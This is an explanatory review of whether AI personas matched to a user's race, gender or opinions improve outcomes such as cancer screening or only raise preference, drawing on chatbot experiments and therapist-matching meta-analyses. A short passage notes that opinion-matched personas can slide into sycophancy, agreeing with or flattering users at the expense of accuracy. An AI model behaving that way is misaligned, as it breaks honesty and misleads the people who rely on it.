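# Does an identity-matched AI persona improve user outcomes or only user preference?

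## What is an identity-matched AI persona, and what would count as a benefit?

An identity-matched AI persona is an AI character whose apparent race, ethnicity, gender, age, dialect, personality or opinions resemble those of the person using it. Researchers have built such characters for health education, tutoring and mock job interviews, and companies let people design their own companions. Psychologists had already spent decades pairing therapists with clients of the same race, and found that many clients want such a match although it makes almost no difference to how well treatment works. The question for AI is likewise whether matching leaves users better off or only makes them like the assistant more.

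ALEX, for example, is an animated clinician that explains colorectal cancer screening in a digital exam room and encourages people to use a home stool test. Its developers can give it a Black or a White appearance. Someone could make two claims for showing the Black ALEX to Black users. One is that these users will like ALEX and believe what they hear. The other is that more of them will get screened.

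Cooks, Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised 2,267 Black and White Americans aged 50 to 73 who were behind on screening to a version of ALEX that did or did not share their race. Matching raised ratings of ALEX's credibility, and of how "customized" the information felt, more for Black participants than for White ones. The difference in its effect on screening intentions was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real effect). The researchers did not track whether participants later got screened.

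Even the credibility result is ambiguous. Each participant's match was the doctor of their own race, so saying that matching helped Black participants more than White ones is arithmetically the same as saying that the two groups, taken together, favoured the Black doctor. Both groups also rated the Black ALEX as more attractive, so it may have been the better-made character.

People's stated preferences are much less ambiguous. In the same line of research, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025), in *Voice and Choice*, offered 317 Black adults a choice of four assistants. About 58% picked the Black woman, 30% the Black man, and 12% one of the two White figures. In a separate choice between an assistant and plain text, half chose the text. Maxim and colleagues write that controlled experiments are still needed to establish whether personalised assistants change health outcomes.

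### How developers and users set a persona

Developers give a chatbot built on a large language model a persona mainly through the system prompt, which contains instructions placed before the conversation that users normally don't see. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) used a system prompt to give OpenAI's GPT-5 a personality and a point of view before 1,000 people each discussed a topic with it for three to five minutes. The prompt set the topic, a position for or against, and an extroverted or introverted manner, including details such as how often introverts use words about social life.

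A prompt can also be very short, and changing one word of identity in it may change the persona's behaviour. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) stated a companion's race in the prompt without telling the model to act out any stereotype. In all three models they audited, Asian male personas still scored higher on a submissiveness questionnaire than White male ones.

Besides its prompt, a persona can have a name, a face and a voice. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) worked with a Black breast cancer organisation on a scripted chatbot for Black women (*A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored...*). The organisation's founder picked the portrait, and a focus group member suggested the name Ebony. Some women in the later experiment were glad to see themselves represented. Others found "Dr. Ebony" stereotypical or patronising,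 and one said "Dr. Melissa" would have worked just as well. Voice used to be the least flexible part because it meant hiring an actor. Maxim and colleagues compared 37 synthetic male voices with a human recording on speed, pitch and variation in pitch. The closest match and the recording produced statistically equivalent screening intentions. A developer can therefore vary the voice from user to user at little cost.

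Users can set part of the persona themselves. According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, they can choose among styles such as Friendly, Candid and Cynical, which change how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. They can also write custom instructions that say what the system should know about them and how it should respond (OpenAI, *Personalizing ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT also has a saved profile of the user, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected email among its possible sources. This profile holds much of what a developer would need to match a persona to a user without asking.

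The model underneath a persona has no race, gender or age. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant as a character that the model simulates, much as an author writes a character, and that is distinct from the model itself. A matched persona therefore shares only cues with its user, such as a skin tone, an accent or a turn of phrase. A Black doctor may also share with a Black patient a history of being treated badly in hospitals. ALEX has no such history, so any result that depended on shared experience between people may not carry over.

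Some identity cues are more superficial than others. Researchers who study teaching software distinguish a tutor's external properties (its image, voice, and apparent age or ethnicity) from its internal ones, which are the teaching methods it uses. Giving a tutor a new face but the same script changes only its external properties. Matching a user's opinions, however, changes the content of the replies and can become sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness.

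### What researchers measure

People say that matching "works" on the strength of quite different measurements. The examples below are typical of each.

| Measure | Therapist | Tutor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference: what people say they would choose, usually beforehand | A client asks for a therapist of the same ethnicity | A pupil picks a tutor from a page of pictures | A user picks one of four portraits |
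| Perception or alliance: how people rate the helper, or the working bond | A client rates how far the two agree on the goals of therapy | A pupil rates the lesson | A user rates how far they trust the chatbot |
| Uptake and retention: whether people start and whether they stay | A client comes back for a second session | A pupil finishes the course | A user replies to the first message |
| Outcome: change in the thing the help is for | Symptoms of depression fall | The pupil solves unfamiliar problems | The user has the mammogram |

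A persona can improve outcomes without raising users' ratings, or the reverse. Ozogul, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the impact of pedagogical agent gender matching and learner choice*, taught middle-school pupils about electrical circuits with an animated tutor. In one experiment, 334 pupils either chose their tutor from four characters or got one at random. Those who chose did better on far transfer (applying what they had learned to unfamiliar problems) but rated the experience no higher.

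Users' ratings can also differ when the outcome is the same. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people took a mock job interview with a photorealistic AI interviewer, and all received the same scripted rejection. Those whose interviewer was of another race perceived more ethnic bias, though trust after the interview was high regardless. Oddly, people who shared only race or only gender with the interviewer judged the process less fair than people who shared both or neither, so the apparent effect of matching depends a good deal on which perception a study measures.

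Health studies often measure whether people intend to act, but not whether they do. Intention is a surrogate measure, meaning that it is easy to collect and stands in for the outcome that matters. It is a reasonable one here, since Maxim and colleagues cite earlier research in which 70.2% of people with a strong intention to get screened did so. But that figure describes the general link between intention and action. We can't tell from it whether the extra intention produced by an identity-matched persona leads to screening at the same rate, or fades by the time the test kit arrives.

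The clearest benefit of an identity-matched persona is a better outcome than the same assistant produces without the match. Greater uptake also counts as a benefit, but only if the service is effective. For example, if a matched persona raises the number of people who act on a screening reminder from 30 in every 100 to 40, ten more people get screened, even though the screening itself is no more effective than before.

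Companions are a harder case because people use them partly for enjoyment, but researchers can still test whether users are less lonely some months later. Some of the harms also fall on people who never use the product. In 2023 Meta launched Liv, a social media profile presented as a "proud Black queer momma of two" that talked about collard greens and fried chicken. Critics called it a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut it down after it went viral in 2025. Wang and colleagues argue that user satisfaction is too narrow a test of a racial persona because it misses harms to people who don't use it.

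### Why anyone expects matching to help

Similarity-attraction is the finding that people tend to like others who seem similar to themselves. The psychologist Donn Byrne established it as a subject of laboratory research in the 1960s. In a typical experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes, then read one supposedly completed by a stranger. The larger the share of matching answers, the more participants liked the stranger. According to Eder and colleagues, the usual explanation is that a similar person is easier to understand and confirms one's own view of the world.

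This bears on software because people often don't treat it purely as a tool. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, whose work Lau and colleagues build on, described "mindless social responses," in which people automatically apply social rules to a computer without believing that it is a person. In early experiments, a synthetic voice or a hint of gender was enough to prompt politeness and stereotyping. If people respond to computers socially and like those who resemble them, they should like a computer character that resembles them. Early experiments on computer personality suggested that they do, though Eder and colleagues found the effect clearly for shared opinions and hardly at all for shared personality.

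All of this predicts liking. To link liking to benefit, Cooks and colleagues draw on a theory of persuasion called the heuristic-systematic model. In this model, people judge a message partly by quick cues about its source, so a doctor who looks like the patient may seem more credible. The resemblance may also make the message feel relevant, so that the patient pays more attention to the reasons for screening. In the ALEX data, people who rated the clinician as more credible did report stronger intentions. However, they answered both questions in one sitting, and someone in a generous mood would give high ratings on both.

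### Reading the numbers

Trust on a five-point scale and symptoms on a 60-point scale have no common unit, so researchers convert differences into Cohen's d:

*d* = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Langevin and colleagues, for example, showed each of 494 Black women one of five versions of the Ebony chatbot. Average trust was 3.73 for the politely worded doctor and 3.54 for a plain version with no name or face. The pooled standard deviation for those two groups was about 0.65, so *d* = 0.19 / 0.65, or roughly 0.3. This means the average woman who saw the polite doctor trusted it more than about 62% of those who saw the plain version trusted theirs. But the polite doctor scored best of the four personas, and a test across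 all five versions found no significant difference in trust. No version had a White doctor, so the 0.3 combines the effect of an identity match with the effects of having a doctor, a face and polite wording.

A correlation, *r*, describes how closely two measures move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. With two groups of equal size, *d* = 0.3 corresponds to *r* of about 0.15. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, here about 2%.

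Each of these figures is an estimate from a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the polite doctor, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.57, which is from almost no effect to a medium one. Intervals also matter when a study finds "no effect". Among Black participants, the Black ALEX multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer about screening by roughly 1.13, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.57. That range is compatible with both mild harm and a useful gain, so the result cannot establish that matching does nothing.

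A meta-analysis averages results across studies. The simplest method assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. Random-effects averaging assumes that the true effect also varies between studies, perhaps with the users or the task, and estimates the average of those true effects. For example, three equally precise studies of a matched persona might find *d* = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0, each with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.1. Both methods give an average of 0.2. The simplest method gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.31, which looks like a dependable small benefit. The random-effects interval is wider, from −0.10 to 0.50, because results that vary this much leave the typical effect uncertain.

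The statistic I² measures this disagreement as the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance alone would produce. In this example it is 86%. With I² that high, the average of 0.2 describes none of the three studies well, and it is more useful to find out what the study with the medium effect did differently.

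## What did decades of research on matching therapists to clients find?

Psychologists took up matching because clients from ethnic minorities were leaving therapy early. In 1977 Stanley Sue published a study of nearly 14,000 clients of mental health services in the Seattle area. About half of the minority clients did not come back after one session, compared with 30% of White clients. Ibaraki and Hall (2014) cite research in which about a third of the minority clients who requested a first appointment did not show up.

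Matching clients with therapists of their own race or ethnicity seemed a plausible remedy, though a clinic can only match clients to the staff it has. Over the next few decades, researchers ran more than 200 studies. Some measured whether people wanted a match, others measured how people saw therapists who did or didn't share their race, and others measured whether matched clients stayed in therapy longer or recovered better. The results varied so widely that several teams turned to meta-analysis.

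### The early meta-analyses

*Ethnic Minorities' Ratings of Ethnically Similar and European American Counselors* (Coleman, Wampold and Casali, 1995) pooled 21 studies in which members of ethnic minorities judged counsellors of their own ethnicity and European American ones. The average difference was *d* = 0.73 for preference, close to the conventional mark for a large effect, but only 0.20 for perception. Both differences depended partly on the participants' cultural affiliation and on the researchers' methods. Coleman and colleagues suspected that ethnicity was standing in for other things, and called for better ways to find out how far people who prefer a counsellor of their own ethnicity are guessing at that counsellor's attitudes, values and skills.

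Maramba and Hall (2002), in *Meta-Analyses of Ethnic Match as a Predictor of Dropout*, analyzed only seven studies. They correlated ethnic match with whether clients left after the first session, how many sessions they attended, and how well they were functioning at the end of treatment, measured by an overall score for coping with daily life. All the correlations were close to zero, and Maramba and Hall concluded that a match was not a clinically significant predictor of who would drop out or how long they would stay.

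Three years later Shin, Chow and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Racial-Ethnic Matching*, combined ten studies from 1991 to 2001 of Black and White American adults. They included unpublished work, a sensible precaution because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a difference. Using a random-effects average, they found no significant difference between matched and unmatched pairs in functioning, retention or number of sessions, for either Black or White clients.

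Seven or ten studies are too few to rule out a small benefit. The two meta-analyses also share at least one study, a 1994 study of seriously mentally ill people in the rural South, so their results are not fully independent. Still, they make it unlikely that any benefit is nearly as large as the preference that Coleman and colleagues had found.

### The 2011 meta-analysis

*Racial/Ethnic Matching of Clients and Therapists in Mental Health Services* (Cabral and Smith, 2011) is the largest synthesis. It covers 154 studies and reports preference, perception and outcome separately. The last column of the table converts each average into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

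| What the studies measured | Studies | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval | Share of unmatched scores that the average matched score exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a therapist of one's own race or ethnicity | 52 | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.78 | 74% |
| Perception of the therapist | 81 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.45 | 63% |
| Outcome of treatment | 53 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 | 54% |

The counts add up to more than 154 because some studies measured more than one thing. The intervals do not overlap, so the drop from each row to the next is unlikely to be chance. But the rows come largely from different studies of different people, so Cabral and Smith's results don't show that clients who strongly wanted a match benefited little when they got one.

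An outcome effect of 0.09 is very small. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, it's a difference of 0.9 points. If 50 in every 100 unmatched clients passed some threshold for recovery, about 54 in every 100 matched clients would. As a correlation it is about 0.045, so matching is associated with roughly 0.2% of the variation in how clients fare. The interval excludes zero, however, and Cabral and Smith describe the result as "almost no benefit" rather than none.

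The averages changed little as the dataset grew. *The Effects of Client Therapist Racial and Ethnic Matching* (Bowman, 2010), Raquel Cabral's doctoral dissertation, contains an earlier version of the same analysis. It found averages of 0.65 across 49 studies of preference, 0.33 across 77 of perception and 0.09 across 52 of outcome. This is some reassurance that no single late addition produced the result, but the two analyses used nearly the same studies, so the later one isn't a replication.

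Cabral and Smith warn that the effects behind all three averages are "highly variable". The table allows a rough check on how variable. A random-effects average becomes more precise as studies accumulate and less precise the more their results scatter, so one can work backwards from the interval to the scatter:

standard error = width of the interval / 3.92

largest plausible spread of true effects ≈ standard error × √(number of studies)

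For outcomes, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 (0.08 / 3.92, or about 0.02, times the square root of 53). The true effects vary by at most that much, because part of the scatter is each study's own chance error. Even with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 95% of the true effects would lie between −0.2 and 0.4. Some clinics might therefore see a small or even small-to-medium benefit from matching, and others a slight harm, but hardly any would see an outcome effect as large as the average preference.

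The same calculation gives an upper limit on the spread of about 0.55 for preference and 0.60 for perception. A spread of 0.60 around an average of 0.32 could easily include groups who rate therapists of another race more highly than their own. Cabral and Smith's averages are therefore a better guide to the gap between how much clients want a match and how much they benefit from one than to what any particular group will want.

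Selective publication is a concern with numbers this small. It usually favours studies that find an effect, so it would more likely have inflated the 0.09 than hidden a large benefit.

### Students, staged scenarios and real clients

Most participants in the preference studies were students, and the researchers asked them about hypothetical therapists. They gave up nothing by asking for a therapist of their own race, whereas a real client might have to wait longer, travel further or accept someone less experienced. A preference of 0.63 is therefore good evidence of what people favour when nothing else is at stake, but weaker evidence of what they would choose at a clinic.

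The perception studies were more mixed, and Cabral and Smith divided them into two groups. The average effect was 0.46 when participants judged a therapist the researchers presented in a staged scenario, and 0.20 when clients rated their own therapist.

*Understanding the Psychological Processes of the Racial Match Effect in Asian Americans* (Meyer, Zane and Cho, 2011) reports a controlled experiment with 171 Asian American respondents. It tested how a racial match with a counsellor affected their judgements of the counsellor's credibility and of the working alliance, and whether the effect depended on how strongly they identified as Asian. Because the experimenters decide who sees which counsellor, they can attribute a difference in ratings to the match. But such an experiment measures only how people judge a counsellor, not whether their depression improves.

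The effect may be smaller because clients rating their own therapist know much more than the therapist's race, including whether the therapist listens, remembers what they said last week and gives advice that works. But dropout could also make the effect look smaller, since clients who disliked their therapist may have quit before they were asked for a rating. If mismatched clients did this more often, those still in treatment would be unusually satisfied, and the 0.20 would understate how much clients as a whole mind a mismatch.

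The outcome studies compared client-therapist pairs formed in routine clinic practice rather than by random assignment, so the matched and unmatched clients may have differed from the start. A clinic might send its most distressed Spanish-speaking clients to its one Latina therapist, which would make matching look less effective than it is. Clients who insist on a match may also be more committed to therapy, which would bias the results in favor of matching.

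Ethnic matching also often comes with other features of treatment that can matter on their own. A 1995 Los Angeles study by David Takeuchi and colleagues found that clients of programmes designed for their own ethnic group came back more often and stayed longer than clients of mainstream programmes. Such programmes may also offer the client's first language and a treatment built around their culture. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 76 studies of culturally adapted treatments, Derek Griner and Timothy Smith found that treatments in the client's native language were about twice as effective as those in English. They excluded studies whose only adaptation was pairing clients with therapists of the same group.

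Differences in therapists' individual skill can also look like effects of matching. *Psychotherapists' outcomes with White and racial/ethnic minority clients*, a study of 3,825 clients and 251 therapists at 45 American college counselling centres, found that some therapists reduced distress more than others, whoever the client was. Some therapists also had different results with their White and minority clients. The differences were small, and none of the therapist characteristics in the study explained them. If a counselling centre employs two Black therapists and one is exceptionally good, its Black clients will appear to benefit from matching even if an equally skilled White therapist would have helped them just as much.

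Staying in therapy is easier to measure than recovery, and some large studies of it favour matching more than the early meta-analyses did. Among 4,924 counselling-centre clients, Ibaraki and Hall found that minority clients with a therapist of their own ethnicity stayed in treatment longer and were less likely to leave after a single session. This is one study, and it also did not assign clients to therapists at random, but it bears directly on the early dropout that Sue had identified in Seattle. Total length of treatment is harder to interpret, because clients may stay longer either because therapy is going well or because they are taking longer to recover.

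### Black clients

Cabral and Smith found the largest effects on preference, perception and outcome in studies with Black participants. Matching made more difference for clients of colour than for White clients, so an average over everyone understates its effect for some groups.

The finding on outcomes is less secure than the one on preferences. Shin and colleagues looked specifically at Black clients and found no significant difference in functioning or retention. The two results can both be right if the true benefit for Black clients is larger than 0.09 but still small, because a meta-analysis of ten studies could easily miss an effect that a meta-analysis of 53 could detect. The two meta-analyses also share some studies, including one from 2000 of homeless people with serious mental illness and their case managers. Case managers also help with practical matters such as housing, so neither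 meta-analysis covers only conventional talking therapy.

*A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* (Jackson, Apilado and Koehlmoos, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about Black clients and cites six reviews in support. One is Cabral and Smith. Another, by Shin and colleagues, found no such benefit. A third concerns doctor–patient communication in medical visits. A fourth examined how Black Americans' mistrust of White people and institutions relates to their use of services, but did not test what happened when they had a Black therapist. The last two mainly concern young people. For adult treatment outcomes, the case for a larger effect among Black clients therefore rests mostly on Cabral and Smith.

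It is still a credible exception. Mistrust rooted in history is a reason to expect it, and studies of Black patients in other areas of medicine, discussed later, include randomised evidence.

### The review of reviews

Jackson and colleagues covered ten reviews published between 2001 and 2024, five of them meta-analyses, and found no randomised controlled trials in any of them. Research going back to at least 1963 has produced a good estimate of how matched and unmatched clients differ, but a much poorer estimate of how the same clients would fare if a clinic matched them.

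They graded each review with AMSTAR 2, a standard checklist for how carefully a review was carried out. Three were rated high quality, one moderate, five low and one critically low. Cabral and Smith's review was rated high, Shin and colleagues' low, and Maramba and Hall's critically low. Nine of the ten reviews did not mention a protocol written in advance, which is the usual protection against choosing methods after seeing the data. The 0.09 is therefore the most careful estimate for adults among these reviews. But the checklist covers how a team searched for, selected and combined its studies, and pooling comparisons of self-selected pairs, however carefully, does not provide experimental evidence.

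Only about half of the ten reviews cover matching in therapy and its outcomes. Two others cover communication in medical consultations. The 2018 review linked racial concordance to better results on most aspects of communication, but not on its quality. The 2024 review found that most analyses showed no relation after adjusting for other differences between patients. The remaining reviews cover mistrust or adapting treatment to a culture.

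Two of the ten reviews suggest that matching may matter more for adolescents. A 2018 review of 27 studies by Anna de Haan and colleagues found that young people from ethnic minorities were less likely to drop out if their therapist shared their ethnicity. A 2014 review of group and family therapy by Ángel Sánchez-Bahíllo and colleagues found that an ethnic match improved family therapy for drug-using adolescents in some minorities. Jackson and colleagues suggest that teenagers who are still forming an identity may prefer a therapist who is close to it, which is plausible, but neither review tested it.

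### Gender, religion and other kinds of match

Gender is a useful comparison because clinics employ many therapists of both sexes, so matched and mismatched pairs are both common. Some clients also have a clear preference. Women often prefer a female therapist, while men typically express little preference.

*Impact of patient–provider gender concordance on mental health outcomes* (Lanni, Denoncourt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 1974 and 2025. The studies covered 562,890 patients, but more than 500,000 of them came from one study of American veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The studies' methods differed too much for a meta-analysis. Most studies found neutral or mixed effects, and statistically significant effects were usually small.

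Several of the null results come from large or well-designed studies. In a US survey of more than 22,000 people, having a provider of the same gender was not associated with a change in mental health over two years. In a study of over 4,000 patients, a gender match alone made no significant difference to dropout, length of treatment or functioning. Another team reanalysed a major American trial of depression treatments and found that a match was unrelated to how depressed patients were at the end, whether they dropped out or how empathetic they thought their therapist was.

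Of the 17 studies in general mental health care, only two found consistent benefits for both men and women, and one of those is hard to interpret. It reported that women with female therapists had a better quality of life than women with male therapists, which is a fair comparison. For men, however, it compared those who had male therapists with women who had male therapists, so the difference could be one between male and female patients.

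A more general problem is that in several studies, female therapists formed stronger alliances with patients of either gender, which Lanni and colleagues call the "female effect". If that is so, women will seem to benefit from matching and men to suffer from it, even when similarity plays no part. One of the studies found this pattern. Bonds between two women were stronger than those in mismatched pairs, and bonds between two men were weaker. Among the veterans, too, men stayed in treatment longer with a female therapist. The ALEX experiment had the same ambiguity.

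Men with alcohol or drug problems may be an exception. Two of the three relevant studies found that they did better with a male counsellor. One followed 600 adolescents and found better retention and a stronger alliance in matched pairs. In the other, a randomised trial of brief counselling for heavy drinking, men with male counsellors cut down more than men with female ones. The third study, of nearly 1,000 patients, found no effect on whether they returned. There are few studies, and the review covered so many diagnoses and outcomes that some apparent exceptions would turn up by chance.

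For religion, the substantial evidence is about the treatment rather than the therapist. *Integrating clients' religion and spirituality within psychotherapy*, a 2018 meta-analysis of 97 outcome studies and 7,181 people, reports greater psychological improvement from therapy tailored to clients' beliefs than from no treatment or secular therapy. This doesn't show that clients do better with a therapist of their own faith, because a therapist can tailor treatment to a client's faith without sharing it, or share it without tailoring the treatment.

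Evidence on age and social background is thin. Writing for the British Psychological Society, Young (2018), in *Does it matter whether your therapist is similar to you?*, remarked that little research had examined how the personal attributes of client and therapist combine to produce a good alliance. One of the few studies to examine this followed 547 Chilean clients of 28 therapists and looked at gender, age and income. The alliance grew more strongly among women with male therapists, the opposite of what similarity-attraction would predict.

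*Attitudes and Preferences Regarding Mental Illness and Treatment*, a 2025 survey of about 170 Americans, found that Christians cared more than people with no religious affiliation about having a therapist of the same gender, race and sexual orientation. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the two groups did not differ in how much they wanted a therapist who shared their religious affiliation. This is more evidence that preferences for similarity extend beyond race, but the survey did not measure whether meeting those preferences helps clients.

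Some researchers have shifted from studying the therapist's identity to studying how well therapists handle cultural differences. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) combined 18 studies relating clients' ratings of that skill to the therapeutic alliance, satisfaction and improvement in symptoms. Therapists of any race can earn high ratings. The weakness of these ratings is that clients who are pleased with therapy may rate everything highly, including cultural skill.

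This later work does not overturn Cabral and Smith's result, though it suggests that adolescents and men with substance problems may be exceptions. The pattern for gender is much the same as for race, in that people have preferences but the average difference in outcome is small or absent.

Giving clients the therapy or therapist they prefer has a larger measured effect on outcomes than racial matching. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy*, a 2018 meta-analysis of 53 studies and more than 16,000 clients, compared people who got their preference with people who didn't. Those who got it had better outcomes (*d* = 0.28, about three times the average of 0.09 for racial matching), and those who didn't had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out. The benefit did not depend on the client's ethnicity or the type of preference. The racial-matching average includes both clients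 who would have asked for a match and clients who didn't care, and a match accommodates a preference only for clients who wanted one.

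## Why does a strong preference turn into almost no difference in outcome?

On average, people prefer a therapist of their own race by 0.63 standard deviations, but clients who have one do better by only 0.09. Race may be a poor guide to whatever makes therapy work, or clients may like a therapist more without recovering much faster. The studies may also underestimate the benefit of matching, if the clients who most minded a mismatch left before anyone measured their symptoms. More than one of these explanations can be true, so it helps to ask how much of the gap each could account for.

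### Race as a stand-in for outlook

In 1987 Stanley Sue, who had documented early dropout in Seattle, and the psychologist Nolan Zane proposed that ethnicity is a "distal" influence on treatment, meaning that it affects the outcome only indirectly. A therapist's ethnicity may affect their attitudes and expectations, which may affect whether therapy works, but the link weakens at each step. For example, a therapist and client who are both of Chinese descent can disagree completely about what causes depression.

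In Sue and Zane's model, client and therapist need to agree on what the problem is, how to cope with it, and what treatment should achieve. A client who regards insomnia as a physical illness and wants to sleep better may give up on a therapist who keeps asking about childhood, whatever the therapist's ethnicity.

*Beyond Ethnic Match* (Zane, Sue and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 33 Asian American and 27 White clients of a San Francisco clinic. Before treatment, clients described how they saw and coped with a recent problem in a relationship. Their therapists separately described how a client ought to respond to such problems by the end of therapy. The researchers then calculated how far the two sets of answers differed. This is more objective than asking clients whether they felt understood. They used the result to predict how clients were doing after four sessions.

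Agreement on the goals of treatment predicted how much impact the sessions had. Agreement about avoidance as a way of coping, and about how distressing such problems are, predicted some treatment outcomes but not others. These results modestly support the model. With 60 clients and several kinds of agreement and outcome, a few links would appear by chance. Clients who "matched" may also have been coping well already, because the therapists were describing an ideal response.

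Meyer and colleagues ran a cleaner test by assigning the match at random. Asian American undergraduates listened to the same six-minute recording of a student discussing stress and course overload with a counsellor, but the disc's cover showed either an Asian or a White counsellor. Students who saw the Asian face thought the counsellor's life experience was closer to their own, and those who perceived more shared experience also found the counsellor more credible. But the photograph did not change how much students thought the counsellor shared their attitudes, which was the perception strongly related to the working alliance.

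A developer does something similar by giving one chatbot script two different faces. The result fits Sue and Zane's model well, but the students only imagined themselves as the client and, as in the ALEX experiment, gave all their ratings in one sitting.

Therapists may not behave any differently with matched patients either. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2020 study of outpatient mental health clinics that found no significant difference between matched and mismatched pairs in how patient-centred the therapist's communication was.

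### What people imagine when asked

People asked about a hypothetical therapist of their own race know only the therapist's race and have to imagine the rest. Meyer and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that people infer shared attitudes from shared group membership. For instance, a Chinese client might assume that a Chinese counsellor has the same worries about family. Ibaraki and Hall cite a 2005 study in which minority clients noticed a therapist's race first and relied on it most to judge whether the therapist could relate to them.

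People who prefer a therapist of their own race may be imagining someone similar to them in every way. The real therapist may turn out to be 30 years older, much richer and devoutly religious.

If this is right, race should matter less as people learn more about the therapist. The averages follow that pattern, falling from 0.63 for stated preferences to 0.46 in staged scenarios and 0.20 for clients' own therapists. The students' reactions to the recording also fit this explanation, since after six minutes they could judge the counsellor's attitudes from what the counsellor said.

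However, wanting a therapist is different from rating one, and dropout may explain part of the final decrease. We would expect this pattern if people infer too much from race, but other causes would produce it too.

### From a better impression to a better outcome

If a match improves a client's impression of the therapist, the best available guide to how much that should help is research on the alliance, or working bond. Clients usually rate the alliance using statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on."

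*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), so differences in alliance are associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. It was almost the same (0.275) in 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, phone or video.

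If a match affects outcomes only by improving the client's impression, and that impression works like the alliance, one can predict the effect on outcomes. The first step is to convert the average effect of matching on perception, *d* = 0.32, to a correlation:

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4) = 0.32 / √(0.32² + 4) ≈ 0.158

The next is to multiply by the correlation between alliance and outcome:

0.158 × 0.278 ≈ 0.044

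The last is to convert back:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.09

A match improves the client's impression by about a third of a standard deviation, and a difference of one standard deviation in alliance goes with a difference of only 0.28 standard deviations in outcome. Together, these figures imply that a match improves outcome by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is the effect that the outcome studies found.

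The prediction depends on which figures one puts in:

| Effect of a match on perception | Correlation of alliance with outcome | Predicted effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (staged scenarios) | 0.278 | 0.12 |
| 0.32 (all perception studies) | 0.278 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 (clients rating their own therapist) | 0.278 | 0.055 |
| 0.32 (all perception studies) | 0.22 (alliance in the first five sessions) | 0.07 |
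| 0.20 (clients rating their own therapist) | 0.22 (alliance in the first five sessions) | 0.04 |

The outcome studies involved real clients, so 0.20 is the fairer starting point, and it predicts about 60% of the observed effect. The rest could be chance, or matching could also help in ways that don't depend on the client's impression, such as a shared first language. All the predictions except the last fall within the confidence interval for the observed effect, 0.05 to 0.13.

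The agreement is only suggestive, because the calculation assumes that a better alliance causes a better outcome. Clients who are already recovering may instead think more highly of their therapist. Flückiger and colleagues checked this in 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both with and without adjustment for factors such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had improved early on. Adjustment lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.22, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also cite studies that followed clients from session to session and found that changes in alliance came before changes in symptoms.

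This is reasonable evidence that the alliance causes some of the improvement. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and, as Flückiger and colleagues acknowledge, they can't ethically assign patients to a bad alliance. If half the correlation came from recovery improving the alliance, the predicted effect of a match would fall from 0.09 to about 0.04.

The calculation also treats a client's impression of a therapist as the alliance itself. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, reports that alliance is related to how clients and others perceive the therapist. But a client can find a therapist trustworthy and likeable without agreeing with them on what to work on. If impressions and alliance correlate at, say, 0.5, the prediction should be halved.

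The effect of a better alliance on outcomes may also depend on how the alliance came about. A client who has argued with a therapist about the goals of treatment and reached an agreement has a reason to do the exercises between sessions. A client who likes the therapist's face may rate the alliance just as highly on a questionnaire but has no extra reason to do the exercises.

Outcomes also depend on many things besides the therapist. About two thirds of the San Francisco clients were taking medication, 87% had no full-time job, and their diagnoses ranged from mild chronic depression to schizophrenia. These factors make outcomes vary more, and because *d* is a difference divided by that variation, the same improvement produces a smaller *d*. Far fewer other things affect how people rate a six-minute recording.

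*Psychotherapists' outcomes with White and racial/ethnic minority clients*, the study of 251 college counsellors, found that all the differences between therapists accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in clients' final distress. By that estimate, moving a client from an average therapist to one better than 84% of colleagues would improve the result by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect of racial matching, at 0.09, is almost half that, so it looks less negligible by this comparison, though it is still tiny compared with the preference for matching.

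But these other influences can't be the whole explanation, because they also affect the alliance research, where alliance is still a strong predictor of outcome. Its correlation of 0.278 with outcome is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.58.

### Clients who leave or never start

Outcome studies usually need a measurement at the end of treatment, and clients who left after one session often don't provide one. Zane and colleagues began with 65 clients, for example, but five left before the fourth session and did not respond when the researchers tried to contact them. The five did not differ significantly from the rest on any measure, but a comparison with so few people would miss all but very large differences.

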